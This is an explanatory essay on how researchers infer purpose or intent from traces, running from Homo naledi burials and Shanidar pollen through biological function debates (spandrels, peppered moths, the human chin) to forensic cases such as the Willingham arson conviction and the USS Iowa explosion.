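One reviewer of the final version of Berger and colleagues' paper, who had asked for the study of decay, changed their mind and now found the case for "repeated and patterned" burial convincing. The reviewer thought it more credible because the team had not inferred symbolism. Another reviewer still wanted to know how *H. naledi* got into the chamber. Today's explorers squeeze through a gap of about 18 centimetres, but in 2021 members of the same research group proposed that *H. naledi* had used an easier route. They suggested that it entered through a shaft in the roof of another chamber, walked down a gentle passage and climbed a sill about five metres high, before a huge block fell and changed the route.

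An easier route makes burial more practical, which helps resolve a reviewer's question about how anyone could drag corpses through such narrow gaps. But it also makes it more likely that individuals went in for some other reason and died there. And it weakens any inference about motive, because carrying a body through a tight squeeze suggests more determination than walking with it down a passage. The route has much less bearing on whether somebody dug a pit once inside.

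In their assessment, published with Berger and colleagues' paper, the editors reported that one reviewer was convinced and the other considered the evidence incomplete. They called the case "improved". John Hawks, a co-author of the paper, described the same outcome as acceptance in *Research highlight*.

The reviewer's praise applies to how Berger and colleagues treat a stone found close to the hand of the Hill Antechamber skeleton. They use its tilt as evidence that soil surrounded it quickly. They find its shape intriguing, but say their data cannot test whether anyone put it there on purpose. In the Puzzle Box, broken pieces of the same bone lie up to 15 centimetres apart, beside joints that are still intact, and the team thinks later diggers cut through older graves. The diggers may have forgotten where the graves were or returned to them on purpose.

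A companion paper was bolder, and discussed what burial, engravings and fire would imply about the minds of *H. naledi*. A review reproduced on Sciety, a website that collects reviews of new research, called its inferences incomplete because the evidence for those behaviours was inadequate. Uncertainty accumulates as one goes up. If there is a 70% chance that *H. naledi* buried its dead, and an even chance that any burials had a shared meaning, the chance of meaningful burials is only 35%. (Both figures are invented.)

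### Twenty females

Xinhua's *South African study finds no male markers in ancient human fossils* (2026) describes a study published in the journal Cell that June. Researchers tested 23 teeth from at least 20 individuals for a protein whose gene lies on the Y chromosome, and found it in none of them. If males and females were equally likely to end up in the cave, and each body got there independently of the others, the chance that all 20 were female would be about one in a million.

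Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but selective burial isn't the only alternative. Every tooth would also have tested negative if the males of this population had lost the gene. The researchers consider this unlikely for a whole population, but it remains possible, since a small share of living men lack the gene. Females might also have used the cave more than males and died there. Berger and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that adults slept in these chambers. All of these explanations predict the same test results, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Finding the male protein in *H. naledi* teeth from somewhere else would be strong evidence against a lost gene.

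Lee Berger, who leads the project, favours the explanation that *H. naledi* treated its female and male dead differently. In National Geographic's *Scientist found 20 Homo naledi in a cave* (2026), he said that females had "an important place" of their own in death. The archaeological scientist Katerina Douka, who was not involved, thought the site might be symbolic unless there was a biological explanation. Even if *H. naledi* buried only females there, the cave might have been a place of honour or a place for bodies thought not to deserve a better one outside. The lack of a male marker in all 23 teeth would be equally likely in either case. In *Inside the caves where rocks reveal the mysteries of Homo naledi* (September 2026), Kockott still described the wider debate as ongoing and contentious.

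### Flowers at Shanidar

In an earlier case, researchers quickly reached the top of the ladder. In 1960 Ralph Solecki's team found a Neanderthal skeleton, Shanidar 4, in a cave in northern Iraq. The pollen specialist Arlette Leroi-Gourhan later found clumps of flower pollen in the soil around it. Wind tends to scatter pollen as single grains, so the clumps suggested whole flowers, and she concluded that mourners had laid them with the body. Solecki published a book subtitled *The First Flower People*. He also wondered whether the dead man had been a healer, because several of the plants have medicinal uses.

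In 1999 Jeffrey Sommer pointed to the Persian jird, a gerbil-like rodent that stores flower heads underground, as a possible source of the pollen. The excavators had noticed rodent burrows near the skeleton. In 2023 Chris Hunt and colleagues proposed nesting bees instead. Some clumps of pollen came from more than one kind of plant, including kinds that flower at different times of year, which would be odd if people had picked the flowers for a funeral. Solitary bees collect pollen from many plants and carry it into burrows, and the team found such burrows in the cave.

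Mourning and healing, as explanations for the pollen around Shanidar 4, both assumed that people had brought it in. The mistake was in that first step, because nobody had worked out what burrowing animals would leave in that soil. The body could still have been buried deliberately, without flowers. Several other Neanderthals lay close by, and researchers now pay more attention to the possibility that people kept returning to one spot with their dead.

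### When an inference can climb higher

Hawkes's order holds up well within a single site. At Rising Star, researchers can say more about how soil covered a *H. naledi* skeleton than about why anyone would have wanted it covered. But even questions low on the ladder may not be answerable. Whether somebody dug a hole is a question about technique, and researchers still dispute it after more than ten years of work at the site.

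The biologist Richard Lewontin believed that the evolution of thought had left too few traces for us ever to know how it happened. Currie and Killin disagree. They argue that there are plenty of remains, because human activity always involves thinking, but that researchers usually lack a well-supported theory linking particular remains to particular thoughts. Such theories need repeated cases, which are hard to find where each culture does things its own way.

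Repetition within one culture shows that people were following a rule, provided that no natural process would repeat the pattern, but it rarely shows what they thought the rule was for. A single shell beside a skeleton may have fallen in with the soil, but the same kind of shell beside the left hand in 30 graves suggests a custom. Berger and colleagues note that grave goods of the Gravettian, an Ice Age culture in Europe, are easy to recognise because they are distinctive and standardised.

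Written texts can show why something was done, but Hawkes intended his ladder for archaeology without them. Egyptian tombs often contain prayers that ask for bread and beer for the dead, so Egyptologists know why people put model bakeries in the tombs. Without the prayers, archaeologists might mistake a model bakery for a toy or a rich baker's status symbol. Texts have their own bias, since they usually give the reasons that literate people wanted to record.

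Living traditions can also help explain why something was made. Some rock paintings in South Africa's Drakensberg mountains show a dying antelope beside a man whose legs are crossed like the animal's. In the 1870s San people described their beliefs to researchers in Cape Town, and anthropologists later watched San healers in the Kalahari go into trance, which the healers compared to dying. The archaeologist David Lewis-Williams used both sources to argue that the paintings show healers in trance, an interpretation nobody could have reached from the paintings alone. Critics question how widely it applies, because the San people in these sources lived hundreds of kilometres from the paintings and, in many cases, long after the painters.

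## When is it right to say what a trait is for?

Egyptologists can learn from the prayers in a tomb why somebody put a model bakery there. Biologists also ask what traits are for, but nobody made the first wing or eye, so there is no maker's reason to recover. Even so, some of their answers are very well supported.

### How selection produces a function

The peppered moth is usually white with black speckles. In the nineteenth century a nearly black form became common in industrial Britain, where soot had darkened the trees. The dark form probably goes back to a single mutation, according to *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012). The mutation arose by chance, but if birds overlooked dark moths on sooty bark, more of those moths survived to breed, and their offspring inherited the colour.

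Saying that the moths' dark colour is for camouflage is a claim about history, because it means the colour spread by hiding the moths that had it. Dark wings also warm up faster in sunlight, but warming is not what the colour is for unless it helped the colour spread.

Biologists still reason as if traits were designed, because selection tends to keep whichever available variant works best. They can therefore often infer which variant probably spread by figuring out which would work well. This reasoning fails when something other than selection for the proposed function produced the trait.

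### A story for every part

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin thought their colleagues used the shortcut far too freely. Their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, compares these colleagues to Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believed that noses were made to carry spectacles.

Gould and Lewontin described a habit among biologists that begins with splitting an organism into traits. This step can already be a mistake. Their example was the human chin, which forms where two regions of the lower jaw grow in different ways. Asking what the chin is for may be like asking what the gap between two houses is for. The biologist then gives each trait a purpose and assumes that selection has made it as good as possible for that purpose. If a part looks badly made, the biologist calls it a compromise that benefits the whole animal. If the explanation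 fails, the biologist looks for another of the same kind. For example, biologists first said that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they worked as sieves. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer explanation might be right, but objected that the failure of the first hadn't led anyone to ask whether the zigzags were for anything.

The best example in "The Spandrels of San Marco" is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. While the male was away, Barash put a stuffed male near each of two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model, and to some extent their mates, much more the first time than the later two. Barash reasoned that a rival is a bigger threat before there are eggs. But the males might simply have learned that the model was a dummy. Both explanations predict that the attacks would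 decline, so the result barely favours one over the other. Barash could have separated them by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid.

Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and those males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that mates might be scarcer in that species, so a male that drove his away would be unlikely to find another. That made both results consistent with natural selection, but only because natural selection could be used to explain either one.

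Gould and Lewontin named several rivals that biologists should consider:

- **Drift.** Gene variants become more or less common by chance. A new mutation that gives a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of ever becoming established. In a population of 1,000, a variant with a disadvantage of around 0.1% can quite easily replace a better one.
- **Developmental constraint.** Parts of a body grow together, so selection on one part changes others. *Tyrannosaurus* may have had tiny arms because its head and hind legs became relatively larger. It may also have used those arms to get up off the ground, as a museum sign in Boston suggested, but that wouldn't explain why they shrank.
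- **By-product.** Some features follow from how a body is built. Many molluscs have the same V-shaped pattern on their shells, including clams that live buried in sediment, where nothing can see it.
- **Later co-option.** An organism may find a use for a feature that is already there. In one flattened clam, the V-shaped pattern forms translucent windows, and algae live in the light underneath.

Gould and Lewontin named by-products "spandrels" after a feature of the basilica of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on four round arches. The spandrels are the tapering triangles of masonry that fill the corners between the arches. According to Gould and Lewontin, the triangles had to be there once somebody put a dome on arches, and the artists made good use of them. Each triangle holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring water into the narrow space below. The picture fits so well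 that a visitor might think the builders made the triangle for it. Moore and Perston later borrowed the word "spandrels" for the handaxe-like shapes produced by random flaking.

### Useful now, but since when?

Darwin noticed that the skull bones of young mammals have unfused joints, which help the head pass through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have these joints too, even though they only have to get out of an egg. So the joints probably didn't evolve to make birth easier.

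Biologists had no word for a feature like this until Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed one in *Exaptation*. An adaptation is a feature that selection built for its present role, which Gould and Vrba call its function. An exaptation is useful in its present role but evolved for another one, or for none, and they call its present role only an effect. Helping at birth is therefore an effect of the skull joints, however much mammals depend on it.

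One animal can combine an adaptation and an exaptation in the same behavior. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water like an umbrella, and the shade helps it see fish. Its wings seem no different from those of related herons that don't hunt this way, so they are an exaptation for fishing, while the inherited habit of spreading them is an adaptation for fishing.

Working out how a feature began is harder than finding out what it does now, and some possible histories may have left no evidence to distinguish them. But Gould and Vrba said that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that the first feathers were not for flight. Since 1996, palaeontologists have found several feathered dinosaurs that couldn't fly. Many lived too late to be ancestors of birds, but their place in the family tree suggests that feathers are older than flight.

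### Dennett's defence of reverse engineering

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought many readers had wrongly taken the 1979 paper as a refutation of reasoning about function. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett, 1995) he called such reasoning reverse engineering. An engineer who takes apart a rival's machine assumes that the parts are there for good reasons and tries to work out what those reasons were. Biologists do the same with organisms, and Dennett's main argument for this approach is that it leads to discoveries.

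Researchers found receptors in the brain that fit morphine very closely. Animals can hardly have evolved them for a drug made from poppies, so the body probably made a similar substance of its own. Researchers looked for one and found endorphins.

A more demanding example concerns genes that behave differently depending on which parent they came from. David Haig and Mark Westoby predicted that such genes would occur where females have young by more than one male and where one parent, usually the mother, feeds the young after fertilisation. A father's genes then gain if his offspring take more from the mother, while her genes gain if she saves something for her other young. Mouse embryos make a growth protein and, mostly from the mother's copy of the gene, a receptor that soaks up the excess. A chicken embryo can't influence how much yolk it gets, so this conflict doesn't arise. The chicken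 receptor should therefore not bind the protein, and it doesn't. The prediction about chickens could easily have failed, which makes it much better evidence than the bluebird story.

Dennett agrees that some biologists are lazy about testing a clever explanation, but he denies that any serious biologist thinks every feature has a function. Even a perfectly designed factory would produce wastepaper that wasn't for anything. He also finds the idea of exaptation trivial, because every adaptation, traced back far enough, came from something with a different use or none. That is true, but it only means that a claim about function must specify a time, because feathers may not have been for flight before birds could fly.

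Dennett's most famous objection is that the builders of San Marco didn't have to use the triangles, which architects call pendentives. They could have put squinches, which are small arches or niches, across the corners, as Byzantine builders had done for centuries. Pendentives provide a smooth surface for mosaics, and the art historian Otto Demus had shown that displaying mosaics was the main point of the church, so the triangles were a design choice. In *One Fan's Pratfalls*, Dennett (1996) accepted a correction from the engineer Robert Mark, who had shown that pendentives also help to support the dome. Dennett thought this made them an even worse example of a by-product.

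Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that "spandrel" can cover any space left over by a design, including these. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what needs explaining. Geometry explains why each corner has a gap to fill, and the builders' aims help explain why they filled it with a smooth triangle. A biologist has to make the same distinction before asking whether a trait is a by-product.

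### What would a designer have wanted?

Dennett could appeal to what the Venetians wanted because historians have evidence of it besides the triangles themselves. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined what happens when there is no such evidence by analyzing the old argument that eyes are so well suited to seeing that a designer must have made them.

Sober argues that we can't tell how probable eyes would be just from supposing that a designer made living things. Eyes would be very probable if the designer wanted animals to see and knew how to build eyes, but not if the designer preferred animals to live by smell. Any prediction requires assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities. Sober insists that these need independent support, which can't come from the eye itself or from already believing in the designer. William Paley, who made the design argument famous in 1802, compared living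 things to a watch found on the ground. The watch is good evidence of a watchmaker because we already know a lot about what people want and what they can make.

Inferring a maker's goal from the object alone does not strengthen the evidence that there was a maker. Suppose a maker might want any one of ten forms, all equally likely, and always succeeds. If there was a maker, the probability of finding form 7 is 1/10. Adding that the maker wanted form 7 raises this to 1, but "a maker who wanted form 7" started with only a tenth of the probability of "a maker", which cancels the gain. The same reasoning would have worked for any of the other nine forms. The added goal also explains nothing, because the only evidence for it is that the object has form 7.

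Sober makes the same complaint about some critics of design. Gould argued that no sensible designer would have given the panda its clumsy "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone. He too assumed that we know what a designer would want.

The best reply to Sober is that people often, and rightly, infer goals from traces. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, objects that his rule would forbid clearly valid everyday reasoning. If burglars ignore the jewellery and take one folder of letters, for instance, a detective can reasonably conclude that they wanted the letters. On this view, the argument for a designer of living things is testable, and it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't tie the facts together well.

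Dennett's example of the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, shows how a goal inferred from an object can become more than a guess. Calculations of how fast its wheels turned showed that it would have been a good model of the heavens as astronomers of the time understood them. Someone could guess this purpose from a few gears, then check it against the rest and against what is known of Greek astronomy. So Sober's rule is too strict if it means that a goal may never be inferred from the trace. But the goal still needs support from something other than the features that suggested it.

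In biology, a selective pressure takes the place of the designer's goal, and the same circular reasoning is possible. A biologist might infer from a giraffe's neck that its ancestors needed to reach high leaves, and then explain the neck by that need. To avoid this, the biologist needs evidence about the pressure that doesn't come from the neck.

### The moths in Majerus's garden

Francis Galton told the philosopher Herbert Spencer that nobody knew the origin of fingerprint patterns. Spencer said one should start from their purpose, and argued that the ridges protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he believed were in the valleys between the ridges. Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges. Spencer's idea was at least a proper hypothesis, because a close look at a finger could refute it.

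The camouflage explanation of the peppered moth is much easier to believe, but it needed testing too. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released moths in a polluted wood and a clean one, and found that each form survived better where it matched the trees. Critics later pointed out weaknesses in this and similar experiments:

- Researchers often put moths on tree trunks, where some biologists believed that they rarely rest. Many experiments used dead moths pinned to the bark.
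- They often released far more moths than would naturally be in one place, which might have attracted birds.
- Some of the moths came from distant places or had grown up in captivity, and may not have behaved normally.

By the 1990s some biologists suspected that migration or physiological differences between the forms were also important. Opponents of evolution took up these doubts, and a 2002 book accused Kettlewell of fraud. Cook and colleagues call the charge groundless.

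Michael Majerus, who had raised some of the criticisms himself, designed an experiment to answer them. He climbed trees in his garden near Cambridge and found 135 wild moths resting there, 52% on branches, 35% on trunks and 13% under or among twigs. Between 2002 and 2007 he released 4,864 moths. Each night he put one moth into each of 12 net sleeves around randomly chosen branches and let it choose where to rest. He removed the sleeves before dawn, and four hours after sunrise he checked which moths had gone. The mix of dark and pale moths was close to the local one, and their density was below ten per hectare each night.

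| | Released | Gone after four hours | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale moths | 4,522 | 963 | 21% |
| Dark moths | 342 | 100 | 29% |

If camouflage made no difference, the two shares should have been about equal. Majerus died in 2009 before publishing the results, and Cook and colleagues analysed them. Allowing for differences between years, they estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 9% lower than a pale one's (margin of error 3% to 16%). Since wild moths live for several days, that is enough to explain how quickly the dark form declined, from 12% of the moths caught nearby in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

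Majerus saw birds eating about a quarter of the missing moths. He presumed that predators had taken the others, because peppered moths rarely fly off in daylight. In a separate experiment, he found that bats ate the two forms equally readily. The margin of error in the bird experiment is wide because he released so few dark moths, and he released all the moths in one garden. The trees there were clean, so the experiment tests why dark moths declined, not why they became common.

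A later experiment, reported in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, used artificial moths coloured to look like real ones to birds. Researchers pinned 500 of them to lichen-covered trees in southern England in 2017, and the pale ones survived better. Pinning the moths is open to one of the old objections, but artificial moths can't migrate or differ in physiology, so the difference in survival must have come from how they looked.

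Few claims about function have evidence this good. People recorded the dark form's rise and fall as it happened, which nobody could do for the arms of *Tyrannosaurus*, so researchers can directly compare what the colour does for a moth today with how common it became.

### Is selection enough?

Majerus's results show that selection was at work, but drift or constraint could also help shape a trait. In 1994 Steven Orzack and Sober proposed a way to test the stronger claim that selection alone is enough to explain a particular trait. Researchers use a model that contains only selection to predict the trait's value, then measure the trait. The claim holds if a model with other factors wouldn't have predicted the measurements better. Orzack and Sober also want the prediction to hold for individuals, because the average can match it even if most animals are far from it.

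Geoff Parker's work on dung flies shows how a claim about what a trait is for can produce a precise prediction. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the last and delays his search for another female. Parker calculated that the best mating time was about 41 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36. His prediction could have been badly wrong, whereas a vague story about trade-offs would have fitted almost any figure. A researcher could close the remaining five-minute gap by adding some disadvantage of longer mating that the model left out, but this is reasonable only if someone then measures that disadvantage in real flies.

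On this approach, researchers find out whether selection explains most traits by testing many of them, one at a time. Arguments and analogies to architecture can't settle Gould and Lewontin's more general dispute with their colleagues.

### What is a chin for?

Humans are the only primates with a chin. Biologists have suggested that it strengthens the jaw for chewing, that it results from the tongue pulling on the jaw during speech, or that it attracts mates, but none of these ideas has won general acceptance. In *Is the human chin a spandrel?* (January 2026), von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues tested three explanations against one another: drift, direct selection on the chin region, and a by-product of selection on other parts of the head.

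Researchers took 46 measurements on each of 532 skulls and their lower jaws, from 15 species and subspecies of apes, including humans. From these they estimated what the apes' ancestors looked like and how much each branch of the family tree had changed. Their null model, genetic drift, predicts an average score of 46 on their scale of change. The branch from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans scored about 120, so drift alone is a poor explanation for the human skull as a whole.

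The researchers then had to separate direct from indirect selection. Skull measurements are correlated, so selection for smaller teeth may also change the jaw. After allowing for these correlations, they estimated the direction in which selection had acted on each measurement and compared it with the actual change. If a measurement had changed in the opposite direction, selection on a correlated trait must have caused the change.

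Nine of the measurements described the chin region at the front of the jaw. Three showed direct selection in the predicted direction, three showed no significant selection, and three had changed in the opposite direction to the estimated selection on them. One of these last three was the distance from a ridge inside the jaw to the bottom of the chin region. Direct selection for a chin should have shortened this distance, and it did shrink by about 10%. That change alone would have looked like support, but the estimated direct selection favoured a longer distance.

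Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues conclude that the chin is largely a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and of changes to the skull that came with walking upright. This fits Gould and Lewontin's warning against treating the chin as a single trait with a single purpose. But three of the nine measurements were under direct selection, so parts of the region may well have had functions. The team also had to use measurements that can be taken on all apes, which capture the shape of the human chin only roughly. The analysis treats all change since the split from chimpanzees as one step, although the chin appeared only in modern humans. Researchers would need fossil jaws to show which changes came first.

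## Can forensic evidence show what someone meant to do?

A criminal court often has to decide what somebody meant to do, because the same broken window may be vandalism or an accident. Forensic scientists supply some of the evidence, and many of them rank their questions much as Hawkes did.

### Source, activity and offence

*A hierarchy of propositions* (1998), by Roger Cook, Ian Evett and colleagues at Britain's Forensic Science Service, sorts the questions in a case into three levels. Source-level questions are about where a trace came from, such as whether the glass on a jacket came from a particular window. Activity-level questions are about what somebody did, such as whether the wearer broke that window. Offence-level questions concern whether a crime took place, which usually depends on what the person intended and sometimes on whether they had permission. Scientists can often help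 answer questions at the first two levels, but the court decides those at the third.

A trace can be overwhelming evidence of whom it came from and still mislead people about what that person did. In 2012 investigators in California found Lukis Anderson's DNA on the fingernails of a murdered man, Raveesh Kumra, and Anderson spent months in jail. The DNA was his, but he had been in hospital, drunk, when Kumra died. The paramedics who took him there went to Kumra's house a few hours later and probably carried his DNA with them.

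An invented case shows how the likelihood ratio changes from level to level. Somebody breaks a shop window, and an hour later the police find several glass fragments on a man's jacket. The fragments match the window, and only 1 in 1,000 other sources of glass would match it. At source level, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 in favour of the fragments having come from the window.

The man agrees that the glass came from the window but says he was walking past when somebody else broke it. The ratio of 1,000 is now irrelevant, because the glass came from the window in both accounts. The scientist has to assess the probability of finding so many fragments on the jacket under each account. Suppose it is 0.3 if he broke the window and 0.02 if he was only passing. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15 in favour of the account that he broke it. If the other evidence put the odds that he broke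 it at 1 to 10, they are now 15 to 10, which is a probability of 60%.

Now suppose he admits breaking the window but says he tripped and fell against it. A fall and a deliberate blow would leave about the same amount of glass on him, so the probability of finding that glass is roughly 0.3 either way, and the likelihood ratio for intent is close to 1.

The wording of the question can make the glass seem to be evidence of intent. If a prosecutor asks the scientist to compare "he deliberately smashed the window" with "he was walking past", the answer is still 15. A jury might take that as support for "deliberately", although the glass supports only "smashed". The glass would help show intent only if a deliberate break would have involved a physically different action, such as several blows from a hammer.

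### Transfer, persistence and background

The probabilities in the glass example depend on transfer (how much material moves during an activity), persistence (how long it stays) and background (how much similar material people carry anyway). Studying these factors is the forensic form of taphonomy. Researchers measure them with actualistic studies, for instance by breaking windows and counting the fragments on the clothes of people standing nearby.

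In a 1975 study of clothing fibres, Pounds and Smalldon found that about 80% of the fibres transferred to a garment had gone after four hours of wear. Police who arrest a suspect the next morning may therefore find few of them, just as some bones do not last long enough to be found.

Background glass varies from person to person, so a survey of ordinary people's clothes would be the wrong null model for a glazier. If the man in the example were a glazier, there might be a 10% chance that his jacket already carried this much matching glass from work. The probability of finding it would then be 0.37 if he broke the window and about 0.12 if he didn't, and the ratio would fall from 15 to about 3.

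A clean jacket would be only weak evidence that he didn't break the window. On the original figures, the chance of a clean jacket is 98% if he didn't break it and 70% if he did, a ratio of 1.4.

### Reading arson from the ruins

Fire investigators used to infer intent from burnt walls, floors and windows. Many believed that an accelerant, a fuel such as gasoline that an arsonist uses to spread a fire, left recognisable marks. One supposed sign was crazed glass, which has a dense network of small cracks. Investigators thought the cracks showed that the glass had heated unusually fast.

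*The Mythology Of Arson Investigation* (Lentini, 2007) traces how such beliefs spread. A US government survey collected them in 1977 and warned that they had received "little or no scientific testing". In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards printed most of them in a handbook without the warning. Textbooks then cited the handbook or one another.

After a wildfire burned through part of Oakland, California, in 1991, Lentini, a fire investigator, noticed crazed glass only where firefighters had worked. In laboratory tests, rapid cooling crazed glass, but rapid heating never did. A crazed window therefore more likely means that somebody sprayed water on the fire. The leading British textbook had already attributed the cracks to rapid cooling, and the mistake of blaming rapid heating never caught on in Britain.

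Experience could mislead investigators too. Lentini gives the example of someone who sees flaking concrete around the remains of a gasoline can. The next time he sees flaking concrete, he infers that gasoline was present, without knowing how often concrete flakes in other fires.

Even a numerical method could go wrong. In the case of Han Tak Lee, whom a Pennsylvania jury convicted of murdering his daughter by arson, an investigator assumed that fire burns through an inch of wood in 45 minutes. He calculated that boards of about 2 by 10 inches should have lasted 4.5 hours, but they had burned through in 28 minutes, so he concluded that somebody had used an accelerant. Lentini points out that charring depth is a poor measure of how long a fire burned, and that fire attacks a board from both sides. At the investigator's own rate, a board 1.5 inches thick would therefore burn through in about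 34 minutes. Lee left prison in 2014, after 24 years.

The biggest source of error was a stage of indoor fires called flashover. Hot gases from a burning object rise and spread across the ceiling, forming a layer that grows deeper and hotter. At about 600°C, the layer radiates enough heat to ignite nearly every exposed surface that burns easily, including the carpet. The floor may then char in irregular shapes that look like puddles, even if no one poured a liquid on it.

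### The Lime Street test

In October 1990 a house fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killed two women and four children. Gerald Lewis, the estranged husband of one of the women, escaped with his three-year-old son. He said he had seen a burning sofa cushion and tried to put it out. But his wife had a restraining order against him, there was gasoline in the car where he had been sleeping, and investigators thought they saw pour patterns on the hall floor. Prosecutors planned to seek the death penalty.

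Folio Weekly's *Nightmare On Lime Street* (2010) describes how prosecutors tried to strengthen their case by having a nearly identical house nearby refurnished to match, down to the same model of sofa. Their experts, including Lentini, fitted the house with instruments, and a firefighter held a small flame to the sofa. Lentini had calculated that flashover would take about 20 minutes, according to NPR's *Arson Forensics Sets Old Fire Myths Ablaze* (2011), but it took four.

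The team then repaired the house and started a second fire with gasoline. This fire took about a minute longer to reach the same stage. The sofa fire had also left the kind of trails in the wooden floor that investigators had regarded as proof of arson. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 1991.

With only one fire of each kind, the test could not show that gasoline fires are usually slower, or how often sofa fires leave trails. But one sofa fire was enough to refute the belief that only an accelerant could produce such a fast fire and leave such trails on the floor. The test did not help establish intent. The firefighter lit the sofa on purpose, but a dropped match would presumably have had the same result, and an arsonist could burn either gasoline or a sofa.

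Other traces supported Lewis's account better than the burn patterns supported the prosecution's. Investigators working for his lawyer found melted pans in the hallway, pieces of garden hose under the porch, and a kitchen tap that had melted in the "on" position. People had evidently found the fire while it was small enough to fight, which fits his account but doesn't show how the fire began.

### The Willingham case

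The lesson of Lime Street spread slowly. In December 1991, a fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed Cameron Todd Willingham's three young daughters. At his trial, Manuel Vasquez, a deputy state fire marshal, testified that the floor had puddle shapes and pour patterns and that the fire had several origins. He said he had investigated 1,200 to 1,500 fires and that nearly all were arson. Texas executed Willingham in February 2004.

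In 2006 a panel commissioned by the Innocence Project reviewed the testimony. Its *Report on the Peer Review of the Expert Testimony*, by Carpenter, Churchward and colleagues, noted that Vasquez's own office had classed only about half of its fires as arson. It also described full-scale burns in which the patterns left after flashover could not be used to distinguish arson from accident. Even fires that started in the same way left rooms looking significantly different.

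A murder inquiry usually starts from a known crime, but in an arson case, as Carpenter and colleagues stress, the jury first has to decide whether there was a crime at all. Carpenter and colleagues thought that if anyone had set the Corsicana fire, it was most likely Willingham, so the case against him depended almost entirely on how the burn marks on the floor were interpreted.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that examines complaints about forensic work, reached similar conclusions about the evidence in 2011. A V-shaped burn on a wall, which Vasquez had used to locate the origin, shows only that something burned there at some stage. Radiant heat can cause burning down to floor level. The deep charring was especially weak evidence of gasoline, because ignitable liquids on their own burn away too quickly to char a floor deeply.

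Investigators also find it hard to tell where a fire began once a room has flashed over. In 2005 Steven Carman of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives took part in an exercise with two test rooms that had burned for about two minutes after flashover. Fifty-three investigators tried to identify the quarter of each room where the fire had started. For each room, three chose correctly, while random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers. Scores so far below chance suggest that the burn patterns misled them. After flashover, a fire burns hardest where air comes in, which can be far from where it started.

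Carpenter and colleagues went further than this evidence allows when they declared that the Corsicana fire was not arson. If accidents and arson leave the same patterns, the patterns can't prove an accident either. The experts cited in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Texas Forensic Science Commission Closes Case of Possible Innocence* had better grounds for saying that investigators should have recorded the cause as "undetermined". That would have been enough for a jury to acquit, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

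### The explosion on the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, gunpowder exploded in the open breech of a 16-inch gun on the American battleship Iowa, killing 47 sailors. That September, the Navy announced that Clayton Hartwig, the captain of the gun crew and one of the dead, had most probably caused the explosion on purpose. The Navy based this conclusion on residue in the gun and a reconstruction of his state of mind.

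Navy investigators found residue in a groove around the shell that the blast had jammed in the barrel. It contained steel-wool fibres, calcium, chlorine and glycols. They first suspected an electronic timer. After tests by the FBI and a Navy laboratory counted against that, they proposed a chemical device made of steel wool, brake fluid and a chlorine compound.

Congress's auditors asked Sandia National Laboratories to check the Navy's work. Sandia's final report, published as GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), used a comparison the Navy had not made. The shells from the turret's other two loaded guns had gone missing during the first inquiry and turned up only in late 1990. They carried the same kinds of fibres and chemicals that the Navy had found on the exploded gun's shell. Other grooves on that shell, which a seal had protected from the blast, carried them too. The glycols were ingredients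 of a cleaning fluid that crews used on the guns, and salvage workers had used a lot of it to free the shell from the exploded gun.

The other two shells served as a null model, showing what a shell in that turret looked like without a bomb. The steel wool even counted slightly against the Navy's theory. When the Navy set off test explosions with such a device, hardly any fibres ended up in the groove, and the heat should have melted any that did, but the fibres from the Iowa still had sharp edges.

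The Navy had also argued by elimination, claiming to have ruled out every likely accident. But Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy* reports that the Navy's early tests of ramming the powder too far into the gun used bags filled mostly with wooden pellets. Sandia dropped weights on real powder, which exploded in the eighteenth test on 24 May 1990.

The rammer had pushed the Iowa's powder bags up against the shell instead of leaving a gap of at least 17 inches. Sandia found that if this happened at high speed, pellets of propellant could break and ignite the black powder in the next bag. About one in six five-bag sets contained a vulnerable arrangement of pellets, and a high-speed ram would ignite about one in eleven of those. The overall chance that a high-speed ram would ignite a set was therefore about 1 in 70, though the uncertainties allowed for as much as 1 in 16.

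That figure assumes a high-speed ram, so it is not the probability that the Iowa explosion was an accident. GAO records that nobody could establish the rammer's speed. To compare the two explanations, one would also need to know how often crews ram powder at high speed by mistake and how often sailors plant bombs in their own guns, both of which are rare. Sandia concluded only that an accident of this kind was possible and that there was no explicit physical evidence of a device.

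### Reconstructing a dead man's mind

To support its account of Hartwig's motive, the Navy used an "equivocal death analysis" from the FBI, in which analysts try to work out a dead person's state of mind from records and what other people say. The Navy's investigators had heard that Hartwig talked about death and had fallen out with a close friend who was the beneficiary of his life insurance. But the policy was more than two years old, and his family disputed that he was suicidal. A shipmate who had implicated him under intense questioning took it back.

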